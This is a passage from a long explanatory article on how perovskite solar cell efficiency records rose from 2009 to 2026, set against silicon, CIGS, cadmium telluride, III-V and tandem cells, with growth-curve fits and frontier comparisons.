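The long lifetimes surprised physicists because the films are so imperfect. A diffusion length of one micrometre and a diffusion coefficient of 0.04 square centimetres per second, typical of the 2013 measurements, imply a lifetime of 250 nanoseconds. *Band-like Carriers* points out that, by the standard theory, films with so many defects should lose their charges within nanoseconds. The discrepancy would be smaller if the diffusion coefficient were higher. Park quotes later measurements of charge mobility that imply about 0.7, which would cut the required lifetime to about 14 nanoseconds. But those measurements follow charges over very short distances and may miss obstacles such as the boundaries between crystal grains.

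The usual explanation is defect tolerance. A missing or misplaced atom can create an energy level inside the band gap, through which electrons and holes can recombine. Levels near the middle of the gap are the most harmful because they readily capture both. In lead halide perovskites, the defects that form most easily, such as missing ions, mostly create levels close to the edge of a band, where a trapped charge can escape with a little thermal energy. This has to do with the bonds between lead and iodine, which place the top of the valence band high enough that the levels from many broken bonds lie near or below it.

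Because perovskites tolerate defects, chemists could make useful cells with simple methods. Kim's group, for instance, spread a solution over the porous film and heated it at 100 °C for 15 minutes, whereas silicon makers have to grow very pure crystals from a melt at more than 1,400 °C. Defects still lower the efficiency of perovskite cells, however, and most of the progress after 2013 came from reducing them.

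### Smoother films, 2013 to 2016

A perovskite solution left to dry on a surface tends to form separate crystals with gaps between them. Light passes through the gaps unused, and the two contact layers can touch there and short-circuit part of the cell. Progress was fastest when several groups learned to control how the crystals grow.

At EPFL, Michael Grätzel's group made the perovskite in two steps. They filled a layer of porous titanium dioxide with lead iodide, then dipped it for 20 seconds in methylammonium iodide solution, which turned the lead iodide into perovskite. Their best cell had a certified efficiency of 14.1 percent. In the same year, Liu and colleagues at Oxford left out the porous layer. They evaporated the ingredients in a vacuum onto a flat surface and reached about 15 percent, according to *Organic/Inorganic Metal Halide Perovskite Optoelectronic Devices beyond Solar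 Cells*. Their even, continuous film showed that perovskite cells did not need the porous layer inherited from dye cells.

Small changes in a recipe could have large effects. In one variant of the two-step method, the methylammonium iodide solution goes onto a spinning substrate. Park describes a cell made this way that produced 22.8 milliamperes per square centimetre with a solution of 0.044 moles per litre. At 0.032 moles per litre, the crystals grew to a few micrometres, but the current dropped to 12.8. The largest crystals glowed the least, a sign that many of their charges were recombining at defects. Within the range that worked well, crystals of about 200 nanometres gave a higher voltage than smaller or larger ones.

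Researchers at KRICT developed solvent engineering, a way to make dense films in a single step. They dissolved the ingredients in a mixture of two solvents, including dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO), and dripped toluene onto the film while it was still spinning. Perovskite doesn't dissolve in toluene, so adding it makes crystals start to form everywhere at once. DMSO binds to the lead iodide and slows the reaction, which gives the film time to become even.

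KRICT's certified cell of December 2013 had an efficiency of 16.2 percent. The fill factor improved most, from 63 percent in Lee's cell to 74.2 percent, as expected from a film with fewer gaps and leakage paths. The voltage rose by 13 percent, partly because the KRICT cell contained bromide rather than because of better quality. Bromide widened the band gap to 1.65 eV, and a wider gap raises the voltage but lowers the current.

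The next gains came from changing the composition in the other direction, using formamidinium, a slightly larger organic ion than methylammonium. In Park's table, formamidinium lead iodide has a band gap of 1.52 eV, compared with 1.61 eV for the methylammonium version, so it can use more of the infrared light. On its own, it tends to change at room temperature into a yellow crystal that is useless for solar cells. Adding some methylammonium and bromide stabilises the dark form and loses only a little of the extra current.

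The KRICT group grew these films by first depositing a compound of lead iodide and DMSO. When they added the organic salt, its molecules replaced the DMSO, so the film barely changed volume and stayed dense. *Recent progress in efficient hybrid lead halide perovskite solar cells* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2015) puts the best efficiency in 2014 at 20.1 percent. By March 2016, KRICT and UNIST had reached 22.1 percent with further work on mixed compositions.

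Far more people were working on the problem by then. Park counts around 1,300 papers on perovskite cells in 2015, almost three times as many as the year before.

### Surfaces and contacts after 2016

Once the films were dense, most of the remaining recombination took place at the boundaries between grains and where the perovskite meets the contact layers. Lead ions with too few neighbours and gaps left by missing iodide ions are common there. Researchers began coating the finished film with passivating agents, often salts of large organic ions such as phenethylammonium, which fill the gaps or bind to the exposed lead.

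Researchers also replaced the contact layers. Many groups switched from titanium dioxide to tin oxide, which conducts electrons better and needs less heat to process. Later record cells often had their layers in the reverse order, so that light entered through the contact that collects holes. In these cells, that contact was often a coating one molecule thick, which has almost no resistance and absorbs almost no light.

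The difference between the band gap and the open-circuit voltage is a good measure of progress against recombination because it accounts for composition. The difference was 0.54 volts for KRICT's 2013 cell and 0.37 volts for its 2019 cell, which had a band gap of 1.57 eV. Park puts the unavoidable part at about 0.26 volts, so the avoidable loss fell from roughly 0.28 to 0.11 volts in just over five years. Each tenfold reduction in recombination raises the voltage by about 60 millivolts. If defects account for the whole improvement, recombination through them fell several hundredfold.

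Between those two cells, the voltage itself rose by only 8 percent, the fill factor by 13 percent and the current by 23 percent. Some of the extra current came from the narrower band gap and some from collecting charges more completely. A narrower gap normally reduces the voltage, but lower recombination more than made up for this.

By 2023, two cells had reached 26.1 percent, one from USTC and one from Northwestern University and the University of Toronto. In May 2025, Hainan University (2025) announced a certified efficiency of 26.92 percent, 0.03 percentage points short of the record on the chart at the time.

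### Above 27 percent

The Soochow group and its partners went well past that mark in the same month, reaching 27.3 percent. SolarBe Global describes this as a certified steady-state value, so a fast voltage sweep doesn't explain it. The cell had nearly the same voltage as the 2019 KRICT cell, a slightly higher fill factor and 9 percent more current. A somewhat narrower band gap and thinner contacts, which let more light into the perovskite, probably explain part of the increase in current. If the gap did narrow, the nearly unchanged voltage means recombination fell again.

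Other groups got past 27 percent by different routes. One was to distribute chlorine more evenly, according to the title of a paper cited in *Long photoexcited carrier lifetime in a stable and earth-abundant zinc polyphosphide*. Chloride helps perovskite crystals grow, but it can collect at one side of the film and leave defects there.

The Shenzhen company SolaEon later announced a cell with an efficiency of 27.87 percent. pv magazine gives its area as 0.076 cm² and its fill factor as 87.61 percent, about two points higher than the Soochow cell's. Dividing efficiency by fill factor shows that the product of voltage and current was about the same in both cells, so nearly all of the improvement came from the fill factor. The fill factor can't rise much further, because the diode equation limits it to about 90 percent even in an ideal 1.2-volt cell.

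In March 2026, another Chinese company, Huarou PV, claimed 27.98 percent. *Huarou PV claims single-junction perovskite efficiency of 27.98%* (Peleg, 2026) gives the cell's area as 0.051 square metres, but this is almost certainly a mistake for square centimetres, since an area that large would make it a small module. NPVM certified both companies' results. Huarou's figure rounds to 28.0 percent, the efficiency of Hainan University's cell, and the two cells have almost exactly the same area.

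### The rate of improvement

From 2009 to March 2016, the record rose by 18.3 percentage points, or about 2.6 points a year. From then until mid-2026, it rose by 5.9 points, or about 0.6 points a year. Within these periods, the fastest progress lasted only a short time.

| Period | Efficiency (%) | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 to August 2012 | 3.8 to 9.7 | 1.8 |
| August 2012 to December 2013 | 9.7 to 16.2 | 4.9 |
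| December 2013 to March 2016 | 16.2 to 22.1 | 2.6 |
| March 2016 to January 2019 | 22.1 to 24.2 | 0.7 |
| January 2019 to May 2025 | 24.2 to 27.3 | 0.5 |
| May 2025 to mid-2026 | 27.3 to 28.0 | 0.6 |

Progress was slow for the first three years because few people worked on perovskites and the liquid kept destroying the cells. Solid cells, introduced in 2012, removed the liquid, and the record then rose by nearly five percentage points a year for 16 months. Progress slowed after 2016, even though the research effort was much larger.

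The early figures are less certain because nobody had certified them. The first certified cell reached 14.1 percent in 2013, and the record rose another 8 points in a little under three years. That was slightly faster than the average since 2009, so the contrast with the following decade doesn't depend on the uncertified cells.

The small differences between the last three periods mean much less. The Soochow cell alone has an uncertainty of 0.6 points, nearly as much as the gain since May 2025, so the data can't show whether progress has picked up again.

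## Why a line below the frontier can improve so fast

Silicon cells reached 25 percent efficiency in 2008 and 28.1 percent by mid-2026, a gain of less than 0.2 percentage points a year. Perovskites gained about 2.6 points a year from 2009 to March 2016. A technology line is the series of records for one type of cell, and the frontier is the best value that any line in a stated class has reached by a given date. Among cells with one absorber in ordinary sunlight, the frontier is 29.1 percent, set by gallium arsenide.

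Catch-up growth is the fast improvement of a line that is still well below both the frontier and its own limit. A cell far below its limit still has large losses to remove, and when it is also far behind the frontier, researchers can often remove them with methods already used in better cells. Groups at the frontier usually have to find the next improvement themselves.

Perovskite cells had a lot of room to improve, but so did every other type of cell when it was new. Perovskites also benefited from knowledge gained from older cells, cheap and quick experiments, and a great many researchers.

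### Distance from the limit

Goetzberger, Luther and Willeke (2002), in *Solar cells*, fitted past record efficiencies with a curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off towards a limit. Yamaguchi, Schygulla and colleagues (2026), in *Overview and future perspective of Si tandem solar cells*, give an updated version. The formula is

η(a) = η_L × (1 − exp(−(a − a₀)/c))

where η(a) is the record efficiency in calendar year a, η_L is the limit that the curve approaches, a₀ is the year in which the curve starts from zero, and c is a development time in years. Every c years, the remaining distance to the limit shrinks to 37 percent of what it was. The gain per year at any moment is therefore the remaining distance divided by c, or (η_L − η)/c.

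The first three columns of numbers below come from Yamaguchi and colleagues, and the last two follow from the formula.

| Cell | Limit η_L (%) | c (years) | Start a₀ | Initial gain (points per year) | Years from 6 to 22 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 29 | 26.8 | 1947.2 | 1.1 | 32 |
| Gallium arsenide | 30 | 20 | 1953 | 1.5 | 22 |
| Cadmium telluride | 26.5 | 30 | 1965 | 0.9 | 45 |
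| CIGS | 26.5 | 25 | 1968 | 1.1 | 38 |
| Perovskite (1 cm²) | 28 | 7 | 2008 | 4.0 | 9 |

For silicon in 1989, 41.8 years after the start, the exponential term is 0.21, so the curve gives 79 percent of 29, or 22.9 percent. *Efficiency potential and recent activities of high-efficiency solar cells* (Yamaguchi, Yamada and colleagues, 2017) cites a 22.8 percent silicon cell from that year. For perovskites at the end of 2023, 16 years after the start, the term is 0.10 and the curve gives 25.2 percent, the same as the best 1 cm² cell in version 63 of the efficiency tables.

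The limits for silicon and perovskites are almost the same, so distance to the limit can't explain why perovskites improved so much faster. At 10 percent efficiency, silicon was 19 points below its limit and perovskites were 18 points below theirs. On the fitted curves, silicon was then gaining 0.7 points a year and perovskites 2.6. Distance explains why each line slows down as it matures, but something else has to explain why c is nearly four times shorter for perovskites.

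Perovskite cells have since covered most of the distance to their theoretical efficiency limit, and by this measure their catch-up phase is over. *Advances in the Application of Perovskite Materials* puts a perovskite cell with 26.0 percent efficiency at 83 percent of the limit for its band gap, compared with 82 percent for silicon and 89 percent for gallium arsenide. A cell with 28.0 percent efficiency and the same band gap would be at 89 percent.

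### How well the curve predicts

Yamaguchi and colleagues trace their formula to the diode equation, but that equation relates current to voltage, and no law of physics makes research progress follow the same curve. They also assume that progress is mostly gradual rather than disruptive.

For silicon, the assumption has worked well. TU Delft's *A Little History of Solar Cells* puts the first modern silicon cell, made at Bell Laboratories in 1954, at about 6 percent, and the curve gives 6.5. For October 2008 the curve gives 26.1 percent, while the actual record was 25 percent. *Magic solar milestone reached* (2008) explains that a revised measurement standard had raised that record from 24.7. For mid-2026 the curve gives 27.5 percent, slightly below the actual records of 27.8 without a mask and 28.1 with one. But the curve was fitted to most of this history, so the close match is weak evidence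 that the method can predict.

Cadmium telluride is a harder test. According to *Full space device optimization for solar cells*, its record stayed around 16.5 percent from 1992 to 2012 and then rose to 22.1 percent within about four years. The fitted curve is roughly right in 1992, at 15.7 percent, but more than four points too high in 2012, at 21.0 percent. After the rise, it is roughly right again. Extending the plateau instead would have missed the rise completely.

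The early perovskite record doesn't fit the formula either. The formula makes growth fastest on the first day, but perovskites sped up after their first three years. The curve gives 13.5 percent for August 2012, when the best cell had reached 9.7. For March 2025 it is too low, giving 25.6 percent when the Soochow group's 1 cm² cell reached 26.9. Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted their graph from a 2023 publication. If the perovskite parameters also date from then, the 2025 figure was a forecast, and its error of 1.3 points was larger than the cell's measurement uncertainty of 0.8 points.

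The limit is the least reliable part of such a fit. Fitting the same curve to three perovskite records (22.1 percent in March 2016, 24.2 in January 2019 and 27.3 in May 2025) gives a limit of about 31 percent instead of 28, and a c of about 11 years instead of 7. Most of those cells were smaller than 1 cm², but a limit that moves by three percentage points with the choice of cells is not much use as a forecast.

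The limits in the 2026 table may not come from past records alone. In 2017, Yamaguchi and colleagues estimated from an analysis of energy losses that cadmium telluride and CIGS could both reach 26.5 percent. The table gives exactly that limit for both, although the 2026 paper describes the curves as fitted only to historical data.

Limits calculated from theory can also be too low. *Establishing the limits of efficiency of perovskite solar cells from first principles* (Grånäs, Vinichenko and Kaxiras, 2016) modelled the energy levels in the cell and put the maximum efficiency for perovskites at about 25 to 27 percent. Nine years later, the Soochow group's smaller cell exceeded 27 percent.

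### Knowledge from older cells

The perovskite line looks steeper partly because it leaves out earlier work. The material was decades old, and *Recent Progress on the Long‐Term Stability of Perovskite Solar Cells* notes that David Mitzi had already used such crystals in transistors. Miyasaka's group had also made an earlier solar cell with a bromide perovskite, which *A review of experimental and computational attempts to remedy stability issues* dates to 2006 and lists at 2.2 percent efficiency. Counted from that cell, the climb to 22.1 percent took ten years instead of seven.

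Perovskite researchers borrowed mostly from dye-sensitised cells, from which the first groups took both the porous titanium dioxide film and the solid hole conductor. The developers of silicon cells had to work out much more for themselves.

Even with this knowledge, progress stayed slow until solid cells arrived in 2012. The 2009 cell lasted about ten minutes, according to the same review.

Dale and Scarpulla (2022), in *Efficiency versus effort*, plotted record efficiency against the number of papers published on each type of cell, which gives a rough idea of what inherited knowledge is worth. Gallium arsenide improved at much the same rate per paper as silicon and the best thin films, but from a considerably higher level. They credit this head start to the industry that makes LEDs and lasers from similar materials, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Kesterite, a compound of copper,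 zinc and tin with sulphur or selenium, is a reason not to rely too much on this explanation, because it inherited methods from CIGS and its efficiency still stagnated after a promising start.

### Cheap and quick experiments

Making a perovskite film takes little equipment, and the steps that form it can take minutes or seconds, as they did in the early record cells. By contrast, the record CIGS cell described in pv magazine's *Researchers announce new 20.3 percent world record CIGS solar cell efficiency* (2010) came from a laboratory coating plant that evaporated several elements together. The best gallium arsenide cells need crystal growth equipment that keeps out water and oxygen.

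Those times cover only the light-absorbing perovskite layer. A complete cell also needs contacts and testing, so a group can't finish one in minutes. Still, a group that can try a new recipe in days will learn faster than one that has to book time on a vacuum system.

Quicker experiments would appear as a smaller c in the formula. If a line needs a certain number of experiments to get from 6 to 22 percent, halving the time for each has the same effect as doubling the number of laboratories. Cheap experiments also bring in more laboratories. Dale and Scarpulla suspect that simple methods without vacuum equipment helped perovskites attract so many researchers, but they have no figures on the time or cost per cell. Their data therefore can't separate the effect of quicker experiments from the effect of more researchers.

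### The number of people

Dale and Scarpulla used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort because worldwide figures for money spent and hours worked don't exist. They searched publication databases for each material together with "photovoltaic" or "solar cell", and matched each record efficiency to the total number of papers published by then.

Perovskites no longer look exceptional when efficiency is plotted against the number of papers published instead of time. Perovskites, cadmium telluride and CIGS all reached 10 percent efficiency within 100 papers and 20 to 24 percent within 10,000. On average, each gained about five percentage points for every tenfold increase in papers. By 2022, researchers had published about 27,000 papers on perovskites, 8,800 on CIGS and 6,000 on cadmium telluride. Perovskite researchers had done at least as much work as the others, but in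 far fewer years.

Under this relation, the record can rise quickly while a field is growing. Park's count of perovskite papers almost tripled from 2014 to 2015. If the running total also tripled, the record would gain 2.4 points in a year at five points per tenfold increase. The record rose by 2.6 points a year between December 2013 and March 2016. Once the annual number of papers stops growing, each further tenfold increase in the total takes much longer, and the record rises more slowly even if researchers work as hard as before.

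Dale and Scarpulla wonder whether the five points have a physical basis, since a cell's voltage depends on the logarithm of its recombination. Voltage alone can't account for them. Cutting recombination tenfold gains 60 millivolts, which adds only about 1.3 percentage points to the efficiency of a 27 percent cell with a voltage of 1.2 volts. Researchers would have to cut recombination several thousandfold to gain five points that way.

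Papers are also an imperfect measure of effort. Companies publish little, and NLR's chart shows that First Solar, a manufacturer, set most of the recent cadmium telluride records. Many perovskite papers are about stability or theory and were unlikely to raise the record. A rising record also draws people into a field, so progress can cause effort as well as result from it.

The slope also falls near the limit. Adding up Park's counts gives very roughly 2,000 perovskite papers by the end of 2015. The total in 2022 was 27,000, about 14 times as many. At five points per tenfold increase, the record of 22.1 percent should have risen by almost six points. Even by 2023 it had risen by only four, to 26.1. The two counts come from different searches, but the shortfall is consistent with a line that is approaching its limit. Almora, Alvarez and colleagues find in *Device Performance of Emerging Photovoltaic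 Materials (Version 6)* that the number of papers reporting perovskite devices has risen markedly in the past three years. The record has continued to rise by only about half a point a year.

### Improvement before commercial production

Economists often attribute falling costs and better performance to cumulative production, because manufacturers learn as they make more units. But perovskites made their fastest gains when almost nobody was selling them. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, studied 13 technologies that improved significantly in cost and performance without commercial production. They concluded that the improvements came from research and development, through new materials, changes to processes and smaller features.

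Two of these mechanisms are easy to find in perovskites. Adding formamidinium gave researchers a new material, and solvent engineering changed the process. Making features smaller, which has driven much of the progress in computer chips, mattered far less. Perovskites improved quickly for a technology without a market. Their efficiency rose from 3.8 percent in 2009 to 22.1 percent in 2016, a compound rate of about 29 percent a year. Silicon took 35 years to go from 6 to 22.8 percent, about 4 percent a year.

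Funk and Magee's cases prove that a technology can improve quickly without production. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because the authors chose only technologies that had improved.

### Lines that stalled

The same problem affects any lesson from perovskites, which attract attention because their efficiency rose so fast. In 2016, *Photovoltaic materials* counted five materials above 20 percent efficiency: silicon, gallium arsenide, cadmium telluride, CIGS and perovskites. Only perovskites had reached that level in less than a decade. Many other materials had efficiencies of 10 to 12 percent, including the four below.

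| Cell | Record in 2016 (%) | Chart, March 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dye-sensitised | 10 to 12 | 13.0 |
| Kesterite | 10 to 12 | 16.6 |
| Quantum dot | 10 to 12 | 19.1 |
| Organic | 10 to 12 | 19.4 |

None of the four had reached 20 percent on the chart ten years later, although Almora and colleagues list published organic cells above that mark. Dale and Scarpulla point out that many recent records for quantum dot cells, which absorb light with tiny semiconductor crystals, used halide perovskites, so their success is not fully independent. Dye-sensitised cells, from which the perovskite line started, gained at most three percentage points.

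Perovskites are therefore the fastest of at least nine serious attempts. The real number is higher, because Dale and Scarpulla also describe several sulphides and selenides that stagnated without becoming well known. Perovskites show how fast efficiency can rise when many researchers work on a good material, but a typical new cell material improves more slowly and may stop well short of the leaders. Dale and Scarpulla found similar progress per paper among materials that had already succeeded, so that result doesn't change what to expect from a typical one.

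Other technologies besides cadmium telluride have recovered from stalls. CIGS stayed near 19 percent for about 15 years before it passed 22 percent. Organic cells recovered after chemists replaced the fullerenes, the carbon molecules that accepted electrons in earlier designs. When Dale and Scarpulla made an early version of their comparison, about a decade before the published one, dye-sensitised cells were the clear winner, and organic and quantum dot cells seemed to be running into diminishing returns. By 2022 the positions had reversed. Dale and Scarpulla described kesterite as stagnant that year, but its record had risen to 16.6 percent by March 2026.

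## Which records perovskites took and which they did not

Whether perovskites have moved the efficiency frontier depends on which cells one counts. In March 2016 the best perovskite cell reached 22.1 percent efficiency, level with the best cadmium telluride cell. By January 2019 perovskites were ahead of both cadmium telluride and CIGS. They have since come within about 0.3 percentage points of silicon, and the best cell with two absorbers is now a layer of perovskite on silicon. But gallium arsenide still has the record for cells with one absorber, and stacks of III-V compounds have the records under ordinary sunlight and overall.

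### How a new line changes a frontier

The frontier at any date is the highest of several technology lines. In symbols,

F(t) = max(L₁(t), L₂(t), ..., Lₙ(t))

where F(t) is the frontier at time t and each L is the record of one type of cell. Suppose an old type starts at 20 percent and gains half a point a year. A new type starts at 4 percent and gains 2.5 points a year.

| Year | Old line (%) | New line (%) | Frontier (%) |
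|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 22.0 | 14.0 | 22.0 |
| 7 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 23.5 |
| 8 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 9 | 24.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| 10 | 25.0 | 29.0 | 29.0 |

For the first eight years, the new line rises five times as fast as the old one but has no effect on the frontier. After that, the frontier rises by 2.5 points a year instead of 0.5. Its level doesn't jump, because the two lines have the same value when they cross.

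Real records move in steps, and a similar rule holds for them. The line that leads at the end of a period was at or below the frontier at the start, so the frontier can't have risen by more than that line did. If a cell type improves by two points in one step, the frontier rises by at most two points, and by less if that type was behind. A frontier therefore can't jump unless some line jumps or a new line enters above the leader.

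Grace (2020) made the same observation in *Discontinuous progress in history*, a survey of past technological trends for the research group AI Impacts. In her example, if rockets start below other craft but their altitude record climbs faster, the overall altitude record has a corner where rockets take over. Two smooth narrow trends then produce a sudden change in the broad one. She raised this among questions for further study because it complicated her expectation that broad trends would average jumpy narrow ones into something smooth.

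A new line can enter above the leader when its technology has to pass some threshold before it counts. Grace describes how aeroplanes took the speed record for crossing the Atlantic from ships. The Wright Flyer of 1903 was about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it couldn't fly nearly far enough to cross. Planes kept getting faster while their range was still too short, so when two pilots made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, they flew about four times as fast as the record liner.

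Secrecy would also make the record jump. If one company had developed perovskites privately and sent its first cell to a test centre in 2026, the record for polycrystalline thin films would have gone from 23.6 to 28.0 percent in a day, even though the cells had improved just as they did in reality. Instead, researchers published results for inefficient perovskite cells from the beginning, so anyone could follow their progress.

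### Seven classes and their leaders

The table compares the best cell without a perovskite layer to the best cell with one. The latest perovskite figure, 28.0 percent, comes from version 68 of the efficiency tables, as reported by pv magazine. The silicon figure comes from Bellini's *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency* (2026), and the tandem figure from PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* (2026). The other figures come from the March 2026 edition of NLR's chart.

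| Class | Best cell without perovskite | Efficiency (%) | Best cell with perovskite | Efficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cells, any light | Four-junction III-V, concentrated light | 47.6 | Perovskite on silicon | 35.5 |
| Ordinary sunlight | III-V multijunction | 39.5 | Perovskite on silicon | 35.5 |
| Hybrid tandems | III-V on silicon | 36.1 | Perovskite on silicon | 35.5 |
| Two absorbers, ordinary sunlight | Two-junction III-V | 32.9 | Perovskite on silicon | 35.5 |
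| One absorber, ordinary sunlight | Gallium arsenide | 29.1 | Perovskite | 28.0 |
| One absorber, no III-V materials | Silicon | 28.3 | Perovskite | 28.0 |
| Polycrystalline thin films | CIGS | 23.6 | Perovskite | 28.0 |

Perovskites lead in two of the seven classes, though in one of them silicon supplies part of the power. Cells with two perovskite layers and no silicon reach 30.1 percent efficiency, which is higher than the gallium arsenide cell with one absorber but well below the two-junction III-V cell.

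The leader among hybrid tandems depends partly on how NREL sorts the cells. When NREL moved perovskite on silicon out of "Emerging PV" in 2024, it put III-V on silicon, which previously had no subcategory, into the same new family. Perovskite on silicon thus went from first in its family to second without any change in the cells. The leading III-V cell, made by the Fraunhofer Institute and the Dutch institute AMOLF, is 36.1 percent efficient and has three absorbers, with two III-V layers on top of the silicon. Among cells with two absorbers, the perovskite tandem leads.

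The gallium arsenide record has been 29.1 percent since at least early 2019, when it appeared in an edition of NLR's chart. Perovskites have gained 3.8 points since January 2019 and need another 1.1 to match it. At half a point a year, that would take a little over two years, and the single-absorber frontier, now flat, would then rise at the same rate. But perovskites are close to their own efficiency limit, and the last point may take longer than earlier ones.

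Silicon's record kept rising while perovskites were catching up. In January 2019 the best perovskite cell was 2.5 points behind silicon's 26.7 percent. Silicon then hardly improved for almost four years. pv magazine's *Solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2022) reports a LONGi cell at 26.81 percent in November 2022, only a tenth of a point higher. LONGi then reached 27.09 percent, 27.81 percent and, in January 2026, 28.04 percent. A 28.13 percent cell followed by May, when perovskites were about a tenth of a point behind. In September the Institute for Solar Energy Research Hamelin in Germany confirmed 28.29 percent, and the gap was back to 0.3 points.

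Silicon has gained about 0.4 points a year since late 2022, more than twice its average since 2008. It sped up just as perovskites came close, whereas a simple picture of two crossing lines assumes that the older technology keeps improving at the same rate. Competition from perovskites may have contributed, though LONGi makes both kinds of cell and silicon manufacturers had many other reasons to improve their product. Perovskites looked about to overtake silicon in May, but that looked further off by September. The gap at both dates was smaller than the measurement uncertainty of the best perovskite cells, which is 0.6 points or more.

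### The thin-film record

The clearest record that perovskites took on their own is the one for polycrystalline thin films, which consist of many small crystals on a support. The chart doesn't show this as a change of leader, because it lists CIGS and cadmium telluride under "Thin-Film Technologies" and perovskites under "Emerging PV". Among all thin films, including single crystals, gallium arsenide is still ahead, with a 29.1 percent single-crystal cell made by the Californian company Alta Devices.

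The early 2019 chart lists CIGS at 22.9 percent and cadmium telluride at 22.1 percent. KRICT's perovskite cell reached 24.2 percent in January 2019, so perovskites passed CIGS between March 2016 and that month, probably in 2018, when the Institute of Semiconductors in Beijing was setting perovskite records. Among cells of at least 1 cm², perovskites passed CIGS later, but by the end of 2023. The best perovskite cell of that size had reached 25.2 percent by then, and the best CIGS cell 23.35 percent.

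When perovskites overtook CIGS, the thin-film record began to rise faster, but only modestly. Between 2010 and early 2019, CIGS improved from 20.3 to 22.9 percent, or about 0.3 points a year. After perovskites took the lead, the record rose by about 0.5 points a year, to 28.0 percent in mid-2026. Perovskites had gained nearly five points a year at their fastest, in 2012 and 2013, but they were still far behind CIGS then. They had slowed down by the time they took the lead, so the record rose only at their slower rate.

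The older materials also kept improving. pv magazine's *NREL updates interactive chart of solar cell efficiency* (2024) credits the American manufacturer First Solar with a 23.64 percent CIGS cell in March of that year, and cadmium telluride has reached 23.1 percent. Perovskites have overtaken both and now lead by more than four points.

### Perovskite on silicon

Perovskites made a much sharper difference when added to silicon. Oxford PV, a company that grew out of Henry Snaith's group at the University of Oxford, was the first to beat silicon this way. PV Tech's *Oxford PV takes record perovskite tandem solar cell to 27.3% conversion efficiency* describes a 1 cm² cell that the Fraunhofer Institute certified in 2018. The chart shows several more records by Oxford PV and Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin (HZB), a German research centre, between that cell and the next one in the table.

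| Date | Maker | Efficiency (%) | What it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Oxford PV | 27.3 | Silicon (26.7) |
| 2022 | EPFL and CSEM | 31.3 | Gallium arsenide (29.1), by this date |
| Late 2022 | HZB | 32.5 | |
| April 2023 | KAUST | 33.2 | Two-junction III-V (32.9) |
| November 2023 | LONGi | 33.9 | Single-junction limit (33.7) |
| June 2024 | LONGi | 34.6 | |
| 2025 | LONGi | 34.85 | |
| By May 2026 | LONGi | 35.2 | |
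| July 2026 | LONGi | 35.5 | |

CSEM is a Swiss research centre for electronics and microtechnology, and KAUST is the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. The KAUST and HZB figures come from Physics World's *Perovskite solar cells reach new milestones for stability and efficiency*. Laboratories overtook one another quickly until LONGi took the lead in late 2023 and kept it. The closest challenger is JinkoSolar, another Chinese manufacturer, which claims 35.24 percent, up from its previous best of 34.82 percent, according to pv magazine's *JinkoSolar claims 35.24% efficiency for perovskite-silicon tandem solar cell* (2026).

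The cell that passed silicon is a good test of the rule about steps. Oxford PV's tandem had reached 25.2 percent shortly before, and the new cell reached 27.3 percent, a gain of 2.1 points. The first 1.5 points brought the tandem level with the existing record of 26.7 percent for cells containing silicon, so that record rose by only 0.6 points. The same thing happened in 2023, when the tandem record gained 0.7 points between the HZB and KAUST cells but the record for cells with two absorbers rose by 0.3.

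Rates of improvement changed far more than the record efficiencies themselves. Silicon had improved by less than 0.2 points a year in the decade before 2018. From 2018 to July 2026, the best silicon-based cell, with or without perovskite, gained about one point a year. The change was smaller among cells with two absorbers. NREL set a III-V record of 31.1 percent in 2013, according to Compound Semiconductor. The record then rose to 32.9 percent, a gain of less than 0.2 points a year over the decade before the KAUST cell. Perovskite-silicon tandems have since added about 0.7 points a year.

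Unlike the other milestones in the table, the single-junction limit of 33.7 percent was not a rival cell's record, and it doesn't apply to cells with two absorbers. III-V cells with three or more junctions had passed it years earlier. pv magazine's *Longi achieves 34.85% efficiency for two-terminal tandem perovskite solar cell* calls the 34.85 percent cell the first certified cell with two absorbers above the limit, but LONGi's earlier cells at 33.9 and 34.6 percent were already above it. The 33.9 percent cell exceeded it by only 0.2 points, well within the usual measurement uncertainty, so one could reasonably date the crossing to the 34.6 percent cell of June 2024 instead.

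The design LONGi unveiled with its 33.9 percent cell in November 2023 reduced recombination where the perovskite meets a layer of C60, the ball-shaped carbon molecule that collects its electrons. LONGi put a very thin film of lithium fluoride at this boundary. A thicker film would have prevented more recombination but also resisted the current, so the researchers instead added small organic molecules to treat the spots the fluoride leaves bare. They also textured the silicon finely at the front, so that a perovskite solution could coat it evenly, and more coarsely at the back, to improve its response to infrared light.

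### How the newcomer helped the incumbent

A rough split of the 34.85 percent cell's output between its two layers shows why the combination works so well. The layers carry the same current, so each supplies power roughly in proportion to its voltage. A good silicon cell receiving half its usual light gives about 0.73 volts, which leaves about 1.27 of the tandem's 1.997 volts for the perovskite. If the two layers have similar fill factors, silicon contributes a little under 13 of the 34.85 percentage points and the perovskite about 22.

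In a tandem cell, the perovskite absorbs half of the photons and gets 22 percentage points of efficiency from them. A 27.8 percent silicon cell would get about 14 points from the same photons, because it turns less of each photon's energy into voltage. Neither material could reach 30 percent alone with today's methods.

The new material can also raise the record without being better than the old one. In this example, the tandem overtakes plain silicon once the perovskite layer contributes about 15 points. A perovskite cell with an efficiency of very roughly 20 percent could do that if the extra layers absorbed and reflected no light. Real tandems lose some light that way, so they needed a better perovskite, but they still passed silicon in 2018, when the best perovskite cells were three to four points behind it. Eight years later, perovskite cells on their own have not quite passed silicon.

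The first perovskite-silicon tandems on the chart, from Stanford and Arizona State University, were less efficient than the best silicon cells of their time. Adding a new layer to a mature cell could in principle produce a jump, since the tandem would start with most of the mature cell's efficiency. But until researchers worked out how to build the second layer, the process lost more efficiency than the layer added.

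### The overall lead since 1976

The record for all cells in any light has not changed family at all since perovskites appeared. III-V multijunction cells held it in 2009 and hold it now. Since 1976 the lead has probably passed from one family to another three times, all of them by the mid-1990s:

- Gallium arsenide cells with one absorber led in the late 1970s. The early records came from IBM and from Varian, a Californian electronics company that tested its cells under light concentrated about 200 times.
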